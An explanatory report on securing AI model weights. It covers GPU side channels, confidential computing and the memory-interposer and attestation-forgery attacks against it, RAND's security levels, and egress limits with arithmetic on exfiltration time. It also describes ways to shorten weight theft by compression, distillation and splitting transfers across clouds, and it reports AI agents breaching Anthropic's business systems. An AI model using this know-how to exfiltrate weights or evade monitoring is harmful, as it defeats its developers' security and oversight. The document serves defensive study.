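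In January 2024, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a GPU vulnerability called LeftoverLocals. GPUs have small, fast "local memory" where programs keep the numbers they are working on. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left there.

On one AMD card, a single query to a language model with seven billion parameters left about 181 megabytes of data in local memory in total. The researchers used this data to reconstruct the model's answer while another user was receiving it. They multiplied the numbers entering the last layer by that layer's weights, which they knew because the model was open. Local memory can also contain blocks of weights during a multiplication, so an attacker might collect parts of a private model over time, though the demonstration recovered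 only text.

By the time of the disclosure, Apple had fixed some newer chips and Qualcomm had patched some devices. AMD planned an optional mode that clears the memory and stops programs from running at the same time. NVIDIA's GPUs, which most clouds use, were not affected.

Someone who can hold a probe beside the chip can also read weights from its electromagnetic signals. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered weights from small NVIDIA devices this way. According to the survey, the measurements took ten days and required around 15 million recordings. A cloud customer can't do this, and a cloud operator has easier ways to obtain the weights.

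### Partitioned GPUs and other results from 2025 and 2026

Since 2020, NVIDIA's large data-centre GPUs have had a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits them into as many as seven parts, each with its own processing units, cache and memory. MIG blocks Kim and colleagues' attack because programs in different parts don't take turns. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the H100's version also protects against spying through the cache.

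Gu, Levine and colleagues, in *Behind Bars* (2026), found a remaining leak between the parts of a divided H100 GPU. A GPU sometimes uses a memory barrier, a command that makes it finish earlier memory operations before starting later ones. Barriers in one part of the H100 slightly delayed certain reads in the others. Starting a new piece of GPU work triggers a barrier, so a spy could detect how often its neighbour started new work.

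Language models start work in different timing patterns, and Gu and colleagues could identify a model from its pattern. They could also determine the exact number of tokens in an answer, with 97.4% accuracy for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. This worked only when the model handled one request at a time. The leak reveals no weights, and it reveals much less about the layers than the attacks on undivided chips do.

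The H200 had the same problem. On the older A30 and A100, starting work didn't trigger barriers, so the attack failed. NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate the parts more strongly, which makes the signal harder to detect, but gave no details of a fix for the H100's generation. Gu and colleagues couldn't test AMD's similar feature. AMD said it would advise customers to follow established practices against side channels.

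The parts of a divided GPU also share its connection to the rest of the machine. Earlier researchers used delays on this connection to spy across MIG boundaries. Gu and colleagues note that this works best when the victim is training a model, because training moves a lot of data in and out of the GPU.

An attacker may not need to share a GPU with the victim. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) found in *NVBleed* that the fast links between NVIDIA GPUs leak information about the programs using them. A company that rents two GPUs in an eight-GPU machine might therefore reveal information about its programs to whoever rents the others.

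New processor features also create leaks. Recent Intel server chips contain an accelerator for matrix multiplication that switches off when idle to save power. Switching back on takes time, so a program can tell from the delay whether something has just used it. Asher, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) call this leak GateBleed. It can reveal which "expert", or alternative block of weights, a language model used for an input. Keeping the accelerator on would prevent this but use more power.

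### How likely these attacks are in a commercial cloud

The large providers usually rent out whole GPUs. They also sell smaller portions, down to an eighth of a GPU at AWS and a sixth at Microsoft, but these come with only three or four gigabytes of GPU memory. The weights of a model with seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and training needs more memory on top of that. Customers who share a GPU are therefore mostly running small models, while the companies with the most valuable architectures fill entire machines and don't share them with other customers.

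An attacker also has to be on the same physical machine as the victim while the model is training. Customers don't normally choose their physical machine or see who else is using it, so an attacker might have to rent many machines and try to recognise the victim by its activity. Researchers mostly skip this problem by running both the attacker's and the victim's programs on hardware they control, as Gu and colleagues did.

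| Attack | What attacker and victim share | Main obstacle today |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky DNN | A GPU and access to its counters | Hosts can block the counters from outside the virtual machine |
| TIMESLICE-SANDWICH | A GPU that runs programs in turns | Whole or divided GPUs |
| Behind Bars | Different parts of a divided GPU | Newer GPUs weaken the signal |
| Cache Telepathy | A processor's cache | Noise, and separate copies of the library for each customer |
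| DeepTheft | A processor with a readable energy meter | Docker now blocks the meter by default |
| DeepSteal | Neighbouring rows of memory | Placing data next to the victim's weights |
| LeftoverLocals | A GPU that doesn't clear its memory | NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected |

Linux restricted the energy meter to administrators in 2020, when researchers first used it for spying. But three years later, Gao and colleagues could still read it from inside a container made with Docker, the most widely used container software. They told Docker in July 2023, and Docker blocked access by default that autumn. Hosts with old versions or custom settings could still be exposed.

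Gao and colleagues also read the meter from a virtual machine on AWS, which shows that it was available there, but they didn't use it to steal another customer's model architecture. The type they tested, c4.8xlarge, is now old. It was the largest in its family and probably took up nearly a whole server, which would leave few other customers to spy on.

GPU sharing is much more common inside companies and universities, where several teams often use one cluster. A spy there would be a colleague or an intruder who can already run a program on it. They might find it easier to open a badly protected experiment tracker or storage bucket, which would provide both the weights and the learning rate. Side channels are useful mainly where the owner has secured those systems.

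### Defences and what they cost

Giving each customer whole GPUs prevents most of the GPU attacks, and giving them whole machines also prevents attacks that use the processor, the memory or the links between GPUs. The added cost depends on how much of the hardware the customer uses. A customer whose job keeps a GPU busy 20% of the time also pays for the 80% when it is idle. A large training run uses all the hardware its owner rents, so the protection adds almost no cost.

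Dividing a GPU costs less and still blocks Leaky DNN and similar attacks, as long as the host never puts two customers in the same part. The rhythm that Gu and colleagues detected still leaks, but that seems acceptable for most models. A customer who disagrees could rent a second part and fill it with random barriers, which costs extra, or combine many short pieces of GPU work into fewer long ones, which takes a lot of programming.

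A host can easily block performance counters, but this inconveniences developers, who use them to make training faster. NVIDIA's restriction failed against Wei and colleagues because it was part of a driver that the attacker could replace, so a host has to enforce such a limit from outside the customer's virtual machine. Even then, the limit doesn't affect attacks that need only a clock. Kim and colleagues suggest giving every program turns of equal length on the GPU, which would hide how busy each one is. A program that needed less than a full turn would presumably leave the GPU idle for the rest of it.

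The obvious remedy for LeftoverLocals is to clear the GPU's local memory between programs, which takes little time because that memory is small. This should happen automatically, but AMD's new mode for clearing it is off by default.

Rowhammer is harder to defend against. Servers generally use error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, but the repair takes long enough that an attacker can notice it and still learn the bit. Rowhammer also works on GPU memory. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits on an NVIDIA A6000, and a single flip could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. That attack damages weights but doesn't reveal them. NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which made the card up to 10% slower and used about 6% of its memory.

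A program can also disguise its pattern by making every layer look the same. If four layers take 1, 2, 3 and 10 milliseconds, stretching each to 10 increases the total from 16 milliseconds to 40. Adding fake operations or shuffling the real ones is less drastic, but *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* still rates the computing overhead of fake operations as high. For a training run that costs millions, even a 10% slowdown would be an expensive way to hide the number of layers, and renting the whole machine would hide it better.

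## Encrypting models while they run: confidential computing

Renting a whole machine keeps other customers away from a model, but the machine still belongs to the cloud provider. The model's owner can encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. But a processor can't do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the program has to decrypt the weights when it loads them. As Anthropic points out in a paper on running models confidentially, the computation needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights.

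From then on, readable weights sit in the machine's memory, for weeks if the training run is long. An administrator who controls the machine can copy them, and so can an intruder who takes over the administrator's account. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by running the program in hardware-encrypted memory that the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read.

### Unlocking a model on approved hardware

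Suppose the company from the first section wants to run its customer-service model on a rented NVIDIA GPU without letting the provider copy the model. It encrypts the weights before uploading them and stores the key in a key service that the provider doesn't control.

The provider then starts a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines, can normally read all their memory, but recent server processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never receives. Intel calls this feature TDX and AMD calls it SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs, which include the H100 and B200 respectively, have a confidential mode that works with either.

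The GPU has to start in its confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that this mode closes the debugging and remote-management routes to a customer's data. It also turns off the performance counters that Leaky DNN relied on. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt everything they send each other. The data passes through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the provider can read but which holds only encrypted data. Each message carries a tag that no longer matches if someone alters the message. Both ends also count the messages, so the receiver rejects an old one that someone sends again.

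The next step is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running. While the virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the virtual machine's software, called a measurement. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, any change to the operating system's core, the drivers or the program that serves the model changes the measurement. The key service sends a random number, and the processor and the GPU return signed statements that include it, which stops anyone from reusing an old statement. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* says the service must not release the model's key unless all the evidence matches the owner's policy.

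If an administrator had changed the serving program to save the weights to disk, the measurement would not match and the key service would not send the key. If everything matches, the virtual machine receives the key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

This closes a gap in the customer-held keys that might have helped at Fireworks. A thief with the right credentials now also needs an approved machine running approved software.

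The same steps work for training, except that the program must also encrypt each checkpoint before writing it to storage. Training hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, are also stored outside the protected memory if the company enters them in the platform's job record or the program prints them to the platform's log.

Large models need several GPUs, which in Nvidia machines exchange data over fast links called NVLink. To use confidential computing across several Hopper GPUs, a customer has to take all eight in a machine, and the traffic between them is still unencrypted, though the newer Blackwell GPUs do encrypt it.

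### How much slower models run

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with and without protection on one machine with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing low overhead, but they also reported some high overheads.

| Work | GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
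| Serving a 72-billion-parameter model, adapted software | 1 | About 1%, 6.5% at worst |
| Serving a 120-billion-parameter model | 1 | 2–3% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model | 4 | 1.5% |
| Serving the same model | 8 | About 3% |
| Serving a 397-billion-parameter model | 8 | 2–11% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 8 | 13% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model with alternative "expert" blocks | 8 | 11% |

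The slowdown from confidential computing depends more on the software than on the size of the model. Each instruction that the processor sends to a protected GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it goes through an encrypted channel. In one test with a nine-billion-parameter model, each step of generating text involved about 185 such instructions and took 4.5 milliseconds without protection. Protection added about 2.2 milliseconds (185 × 12 microseconds), making each step about 50% longer. Software that bundles a step's instructions together avoids most of this delay.

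The 8-billion-parameter model slowed down for a related reason. Serving software usually copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which almost eliminated the slowdown on a single GPU. Popular serving programs did not yet do this by default, so a company that switches on confidential mode may still see the larger slowdown.

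With several GPUs, the remaining slowdown comes mostly from encrypting the traffic between them. Splitting the 229-billion-parameter model over eight GPUs instead of four doubled the share of speed lost to encryption and made the model only slightly faster. The slowdown is also larger for short answers, because the GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt. On eight GPUs, encryption reduced speed by 14% for answers of 256 tokens.

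Loading a model is much slower under protection. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes a second into a protected GPU and 51.6 into an unprotected one. At those speeds, a 140-gigabyte model takes 40 seconds to load instead of three. The delay hardly matters to a company that loads one model and leaves it running, but it matters to a host that keeps switching between customers' models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues at the University of Murcia and IBM Research tested this case on a single H100. The GPU did 45–70% more work without protection, so protection reduced the work it did by 31–41%.

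A 13% slowdown in training adds about $130,000 to a run that would otherwise cost $1 million, which seems a reasonable price for keeping a valuable model's weights from the provider. The slowdown rose to 24% with an 8-bit number format, but there was little reason to use that format on this machine because it was slower than the 16-bit format even without protection.

These figures apply to fine-tuning on one machine. The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs across many machines, and data normally goes straight from one GPU's memory to another's. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to travel through the processors and their bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect, and it could be far larger than 13%. They expect new hardware to remove this detour by bringing GPUs and network cards directly into the protected area.

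### Who offers it

Google Cloud rents out confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs and Intel's TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The blog Unmitigated Risk reports that Google announced clusters of these machines, for both training and serving, in May 2025. It also lists Microsoft and Amazon among the clouds that began promoting confidential computing for AI in 2024.

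Much of this activity aims to protect users' data. Meta, for example, uses confidential computing in Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages without letting Meta read them. A company that wants to protect its weights uses the same hardware, but the model's owner, rather than the user, checks the machine before sending the key.

AI developers have also shown interest in that use. In May 2024, OpenAI proposed that weights should stay encrypted until they reach a GPU that can prove its identity. Anthropic's paper describes how a model's owner can keep the weights and architecture secret without trusting the company that supplies the data or the one that runs the machine.

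### Attacks on the encrypted memory

A server's memory chips are separate from its processor, and someone who can open the machine can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between them. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers used strong encryption that guards against this, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect a terabyte, processor makers chose a simpler method with fewer guarantees. Researchers have exploited the missing guarantees in a series of attacks since 2025.

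| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | The server's memory and its software | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | The server's memory and its software | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The server's memory and its software | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | The server's memory, briefly, and its software | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
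| Mior (2026) | The server's software only | None | AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a virtual machine. TDX still relies on SGX because Intel's system for signing attestations runs inside it.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that a given value at a given place in memory always looks the same after encryption, so an observer who can't read the values can still see when one recurs. When an Intel chip signs an attestation, it looks up table entries determined by the secret key. The researchers recorded the encrypted entries, recognised them when the chip used them again, and worked out the key from the sequence. With WireTap this took less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The WireTap team built its interposer from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's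 *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

WireTap worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) did the same with DDR5, which current servers use. Anyone with the stolen key can sign false statements that a machine is a genuine, up-to-date TDX machine.

They also got past the GPU check without breaking the GPU itself, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Their programs passed NVIDIA's check while running with no protection. This worked because the only link between the GPU's attestation and the processor it was supposed to be working with was the processor's own attestation, which they could now forge.

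For a model's owner, this is worse than an attack on one server. The attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and request the model's key from there. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel chip, it will send the model's key to the attacker's unprotected machine. The attacker also needs the encrypted weights, but could get those with a stolen storage credential.

Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with the memory instead of only watching it. Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects the processor to the wrong place in memory. KU Leuven says maintenance staff with limited access to a server could carry it out without leaving a trace. Battering RAM works only on DDR4, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

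*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) does similar damage on DDR5 with an interposer that makes the memory discard some of the processor's writes. The old contents stay in place, and the processor accepts them because they still decrypt correctly and it cannot tell whether they are current.

On Intel TDX, they used this to read another virtual machine's memory, which could contain a model's weights or its key. They also started their own virtual machine and overwrote its measurement with that of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation. A key service would presumably send a model's key to that machine. TDX's optional, stronger mode prevents the first attack but not the second.

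A small security processor inside AMD's chips sets up the protection when the server starts. *Mior* (2026) describes how someone who controls the server's software can divert that processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, without visiting the data centre. The set-up appears to succeed, but the protection is never in place, so the attacker can read the virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. This is the most serious of the five attacks for a customer who wants protection from the provider's administrators, because administrators control the server's software.

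Attestation can also fail without any fault in the chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who studied how programs combine attestation with an encrypted connection. A user's program can check a genuine server and still encrypt its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing.

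### The chip makers' answer

Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to resist this kind of physical attack. Intel (2025) called WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope and declined to register them as vulnerabilities, although it noted that the stronger memory mode on newer processors helps against Battering RAM. A month later, Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new attack did not change its position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't fix the encryption in existing processors.

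NVIDIA's position is less consistent. Its August 2025 white paper, published two months before TEE.fail, listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and mentioned interposers on DDR memory. But its *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks among the things its design doesn't protect against.

The chip makers documented these limits, Intel as early as 2021. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the provider, and the provider always has physical access. It protects them from administrators and intruders who work remotely. They still have to trust the provider to guard its buildings and vet its technicians.

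That requires much less trust, provided the key service knows which buildings the machines are in. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing keys only to particular processors known to be in secure data centres. Intel says providers can already show which machines they control. This restriction would stop the attacker with a server at home, but not a technician who tampers with an approved machine. Mior is different because it doesn't depend on access to the hardware. Attestation covers the version of the chip's internal software, so when a chip maker repairs a fault of this kind, a key service can refuse machines without the repair.

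### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a model on machines they control, perhaps because the law requires their data to stay in the country. The developer then has to hand over the weights and rely on a contract, which is how Mistral lost control of Miqu.

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published a proposed standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest. As *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it, the developer signs a list of conditions and delivers the weights encrypted. When the customer starts the model, the customer's machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and returns attestations that include it. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, the certificates haven't been revoked, and the evidence is fresh. It then encrypts the model's key so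 that only that launch can use it. The developer can withdraw access later.

This would probably have prevented the Miqu leak, because the customer's employee would have had only encrypted files to upload.

The public demonstration gives little evidence that the system works on real hardware. It runs the broker and the model's side in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. The standard comes with 91 tests, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so passing them shows only that the code's logic is right. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google.

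A harder problem is that the broker can't distinguish a genuine attestation from one signed with a stolen key, as OPAQUE acknowledges. This matters more here than in a public cloud because the standard is meant for weights on the customer's own premises, where a dishonest customer has plenty of time to open the server and attach an interposer. Protecting a model worth millions may then depend on whether the customer will spend $159 on parts and find someone skilled enough to use them. The system should still work well against careless employees and outside intruders, who are the more common problem.

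### Leaks that encryption doesn't prevent

A confidential virtual machine's answers to queries leave the protected memory in readable form, so a customer can still use them to solve for the weights of a small model or distil a large one. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, warns that guarding the weight files isn't enough, because detailed answers in large numbers are valuable too.

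Attestation shows that the approved software is running, but not that it is safe. NVIDIA says its design doesn't cover faults in the program that serves the model, or programs that log the data they handle. If the approved program loads pickle files, a malicious file can run code inside the protected memory, where the weights are readable. The sabotaged library in *(A)iSpy* would also have passed attestation if the company had included it in the approved version. The best precaution is to keep the approved software small. NVIDIA recommends including only what is needed to serve the model and disabling remote login.

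Some information also leaks despite the encryption, such as the times when the GPU is busy. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, found that the GPU's command queue leaves some of its bookkeeping data unencrypted. That data is unlikely to reveal weights by itself. But according to Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights by watching encrypted memory change. NVIDIA also lists side channels among the threats its design doesn't cover.

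### Computing on encrypted data

Two other techniques don't require trusting a chip. Homomorphic encryption allows addition and multiplication on encrypted numbers, so a host can run a model without decrypting it. Secure multiparty computation splits each number among several servers. For example, a weight of 7 might become 103 on one server and −96 on another. To multiply it by 5, the servers calculate 515 and −480, which add up to 35. The weight stays hidden unless the servers share their numbers.

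Both are extremely slow for language models. Nonlinear steps are the main difficulty, because homomorphic schemes can only approximate them and servers that share numbers have to exchange messages for each one. In 2023, a three-server system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. That is roughly 10,000 times slower than a single GPU, which normally produces dozens of tokens a second. Even a hundredfold speedup would leave PUMA with far more overhead than confidential computing has at its worst.

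The techniques are practical for small models. A logistic model with 40 inputs needs only 40 multiplications, which a server can do on encrypted numbers in well under a second.

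## Protecting weights from someone already inside: security levels and outbound limits

Encrypted memory hides a model from whoever runs the machine, but staff at the company that owns the model still test, fine-tune and deploy it. One of them could steal the weights, and so could an intruder who takes over a staff account. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to stop such thieves, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts in security and AI.

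RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine groups. Some, such as exposed credentials and badly configured systems, are familiar from Fireworks and Hugging Face. Others, such as bribing an employee or getting an accomplice hired, need little or no hacking. One needs only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Most have worked against real organisations, though seldom to steal a leading AI model. A company with excellent software security can still lose its model to a bribed engineer, because strong defences against one group of routes don't make up for weak defences against another.

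### Five security levels

RAND defined five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and designed a security level to resist each. It asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level whose attacker could realistically use the route it blocks. If a criminal gang can't use a route but an intelligence agency can, the defence against that route first appears at level 4. Eight of the 38 routes are like this, and a company that thinks only about ordinary criminals could easily overlook them.

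| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; tools that make weights hard to copy | 2 |
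| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network | 8 |

Each level includes everything below it. RAND says that nobody can currently reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment doesn't exist yet.

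The security levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lower levels are better supported, because the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only about details of SL3.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

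RAND (2024) names eight urgent priorities without ranking them, and estimated that leading developers could achieve most of them within about a year:

- write a security plan aimed specifically at the theft of weights
- keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access
- make the tools that people use to work with the model resistant to copying
- set up a programme against insider threats
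- build several layers of defence
- hire outside experts to attack the system
- use confidential computing

Gathering the copies together probably has to come early, because a company can't watch or limit access to a copy it has forgotten about.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A larger group is more likely to include someone willing to steal the weights. If each person has a 1% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is roughly 87% in a group of 200 and 18% in a group of 20.

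Tools that make weights hard to copy also make it more practical to limit direct access to a few people. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a model answers 1,000 test questions can get the answers through a program that doesn't let them open the weight files.

The experts strongly supported confidential computing, but in mid-2024 RAND still considered it unready for production. Cloud customers can now rent it, but the attacks on it since 2025 are a good reason to treat it as one layer of defense among several.

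### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), ASL-3's security measures aim to protect weights from non-state attackers. SL3, a level in RAND's separate scheme, covers roughly the same range of attackers. Anthropic mentions more than 100 controls and names a few.

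One is two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve any access to the weights. A stolen password is then not enough, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. In the example above, the chance that a group of 20 contains two willing thieves is less than 2%. For a group of 200 it is still 60%, so two-party authorisation works much better when few people have access.

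The programs that serve a model are harder to protect with human approval, because they load the weights whenever a machine restarts and a person can't approve every restart. Someone who can alter such a program may not need to request the weights. Anthropic also tightened its procedures for approving changes to its systems, which should help prevent this.

Another control, binary allowlisting, lets a computer run only programs on an approved list. Such a list would have made things harder for the intruders who ran their own program on Fireworks' development machines. But someone can still misuse an approved program, and most computers need at least one that copies files.

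The third is a limit on outgoing data, known as an egress limit. Anthropic's version, which it calls "preliminary", restricts how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks like model weights leaving. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed, even after taking over much of the company's systems. To set up the limits, the company also had to learn what data normally leaves its network, which improved its ability to detect other intrusions.

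### How long a theft takes under an egress limit

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 93 days at one megabit a second.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
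| 70-billion-parameter model, 16 bits each | 140 gigabytes | 3 hours | 13 days |
| Adapter | 100 megabytes | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| File of training hyperparameters | 2 kilobytes | Almost no time | Almost no time |

An egress limit therefore protects large models but does very little for small secrets. An adapter could be stolen in 13 minutes, which is probably too short for anyone to react. Stretching that theft to 93 days would require limiting outbound traffic to about 100 bits, or roughly 12 characters of text, per second.

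Even for a large model, the limit only delays the theft, and someone has to find the intruder before the copying finishes. Criminals who want a quick sale may not wait three months, but states may. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. In that time a state could copy the whole trillion-parameter model at one megabit a second, though the developer might have a better one by the time the copy is complete.

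How low the limit can go depends on what the system normally sends. A token of text takes about four bytes, so a service that produces a million tokens a second sends only about 32 megabits a second of plain text. A thief using all of that capacity would need about three days to send the terabyte. If the limit is split evenly across 1,000 machines, a thief who controls one machine would need about eight years. Formatting adds to the traffic, but even if each machine's limit were ten times higher, the theft would take more than nine months. A service that sends images or video needs much higher limits.

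RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each view seems reasonable for some systems. A machine that only answers questions in text can work under a tight limit, but a research cluster that constantly moves checkpoints would need many exceptions.

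A network limit also doesn't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. RAND's SL4 bans devices near the machines that store the weights.

### Compression, bulk transfers and many clouds

A thief can shrink the model before sending it. Rounding each parameter from 8 bits to 4 halves the file, which cuts the transfer time from 93 days to 46. The leaked Miqu model was still useful after similar rounding. Rounding much further tends to damage a model, so the time saved is limited, and the owner can compensate by basing the outbound limit on the size of a 4-bit copy.

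Distillation could shorten the transfer far more. A thief with enough computing power inside the network could train a 10-billion-parameter copy of the model. At 4 bits per parameter, the copy would take up five gigabytes and could be sent out in 11 hours at one megabit per second. It would be much weaker than the original, and training it would occupy expensive chips whose use the company presumably tracks. A company that relies on an egress limit should therefore also monitor how its own hardware is used.

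Legitimate bulk transfers are a bigger problem. If a developer sends its one-terabyte model to ten data centres every month, a limit high enough to allow this would also let a thief send out a copy in three days. The developer can instead keep the limit low for ordinary traffic and move models over a separate connection that leads only to its own data centres, encrypting the files and requiring two people to approve each transfer. A thief could still try to misuse that connection, but the files would arrive at another guarded site.

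Keeping copies of a model in several clouds gives an intruder more places to try. An intruder in five clouds, each limited to one megabit a second, could take a fifth of the model from each and finish in under 19 days. More likely, the intruder would find the cloud with the loosest limit and take everything from there. RAND's advice to keep copies on few systems applies here, but a developer that needs several clouds to get enough chips can require the same limit in each and add up the outgoing traffic in one place.

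The limit works less well for a shared host such as Fireworks. If customers can download their own models, large files leave its servers all the time, and the host has to tell an owner's download from a thief's. It could ask the owner to confirm each download through a second channel, which would be only a small nuisance because most customers rarely download their models.

### Commitments and tests in 2026

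RAND noted in 2024 that the safety policies of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet contain concrete security plans. Anthropic's ASL-3 documents partly filled this gap, but they are the company's own description of its defences. Anthropic wrote that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect", and its announcement gives no figure for the egress limit.

In February, Anthropic (2026) published a third version of its safety policy, which it called a "voluntary framework". The policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had reached version 3.4 by July 8. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that the new policy comes with a public list of goals. One of the security goals was to launch ambitious research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of protection.

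According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company met this goal on April 2 by choosing two research projects and starting work on them. That is easy to verify but doesn't yet make any weights safer. Anthropic also removes some details from the public list so that attackers learn less about its current protections, which is sensible but leaves outsiders with less to check.

Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees it, has had the power since April to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. A reviewer may spot a weak argument in a report, but only a test can show whether a terabyte can leave the network. RAND's SL4 includes such tests, in which both people and programs try to take the weights out. A company could let an outside team try this with a dummy file the size of its model, then publish how much got out before the alarm went off.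 The public would learn a great deal from the result, and the company wouldn't have to reveal how the alarm works.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software that Anthropic had connected to its systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the information within reach. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they did not reach source code, users' conversations or model weights.

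Cathedral's draft report called this a "wake-up call" for American companies and described a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and existing defences. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the risk to national security. It also said Cathedral had broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays researchers for finding flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

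Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report and said the researchers had found a significant problem, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). He thought connected outside software was a hard problem for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

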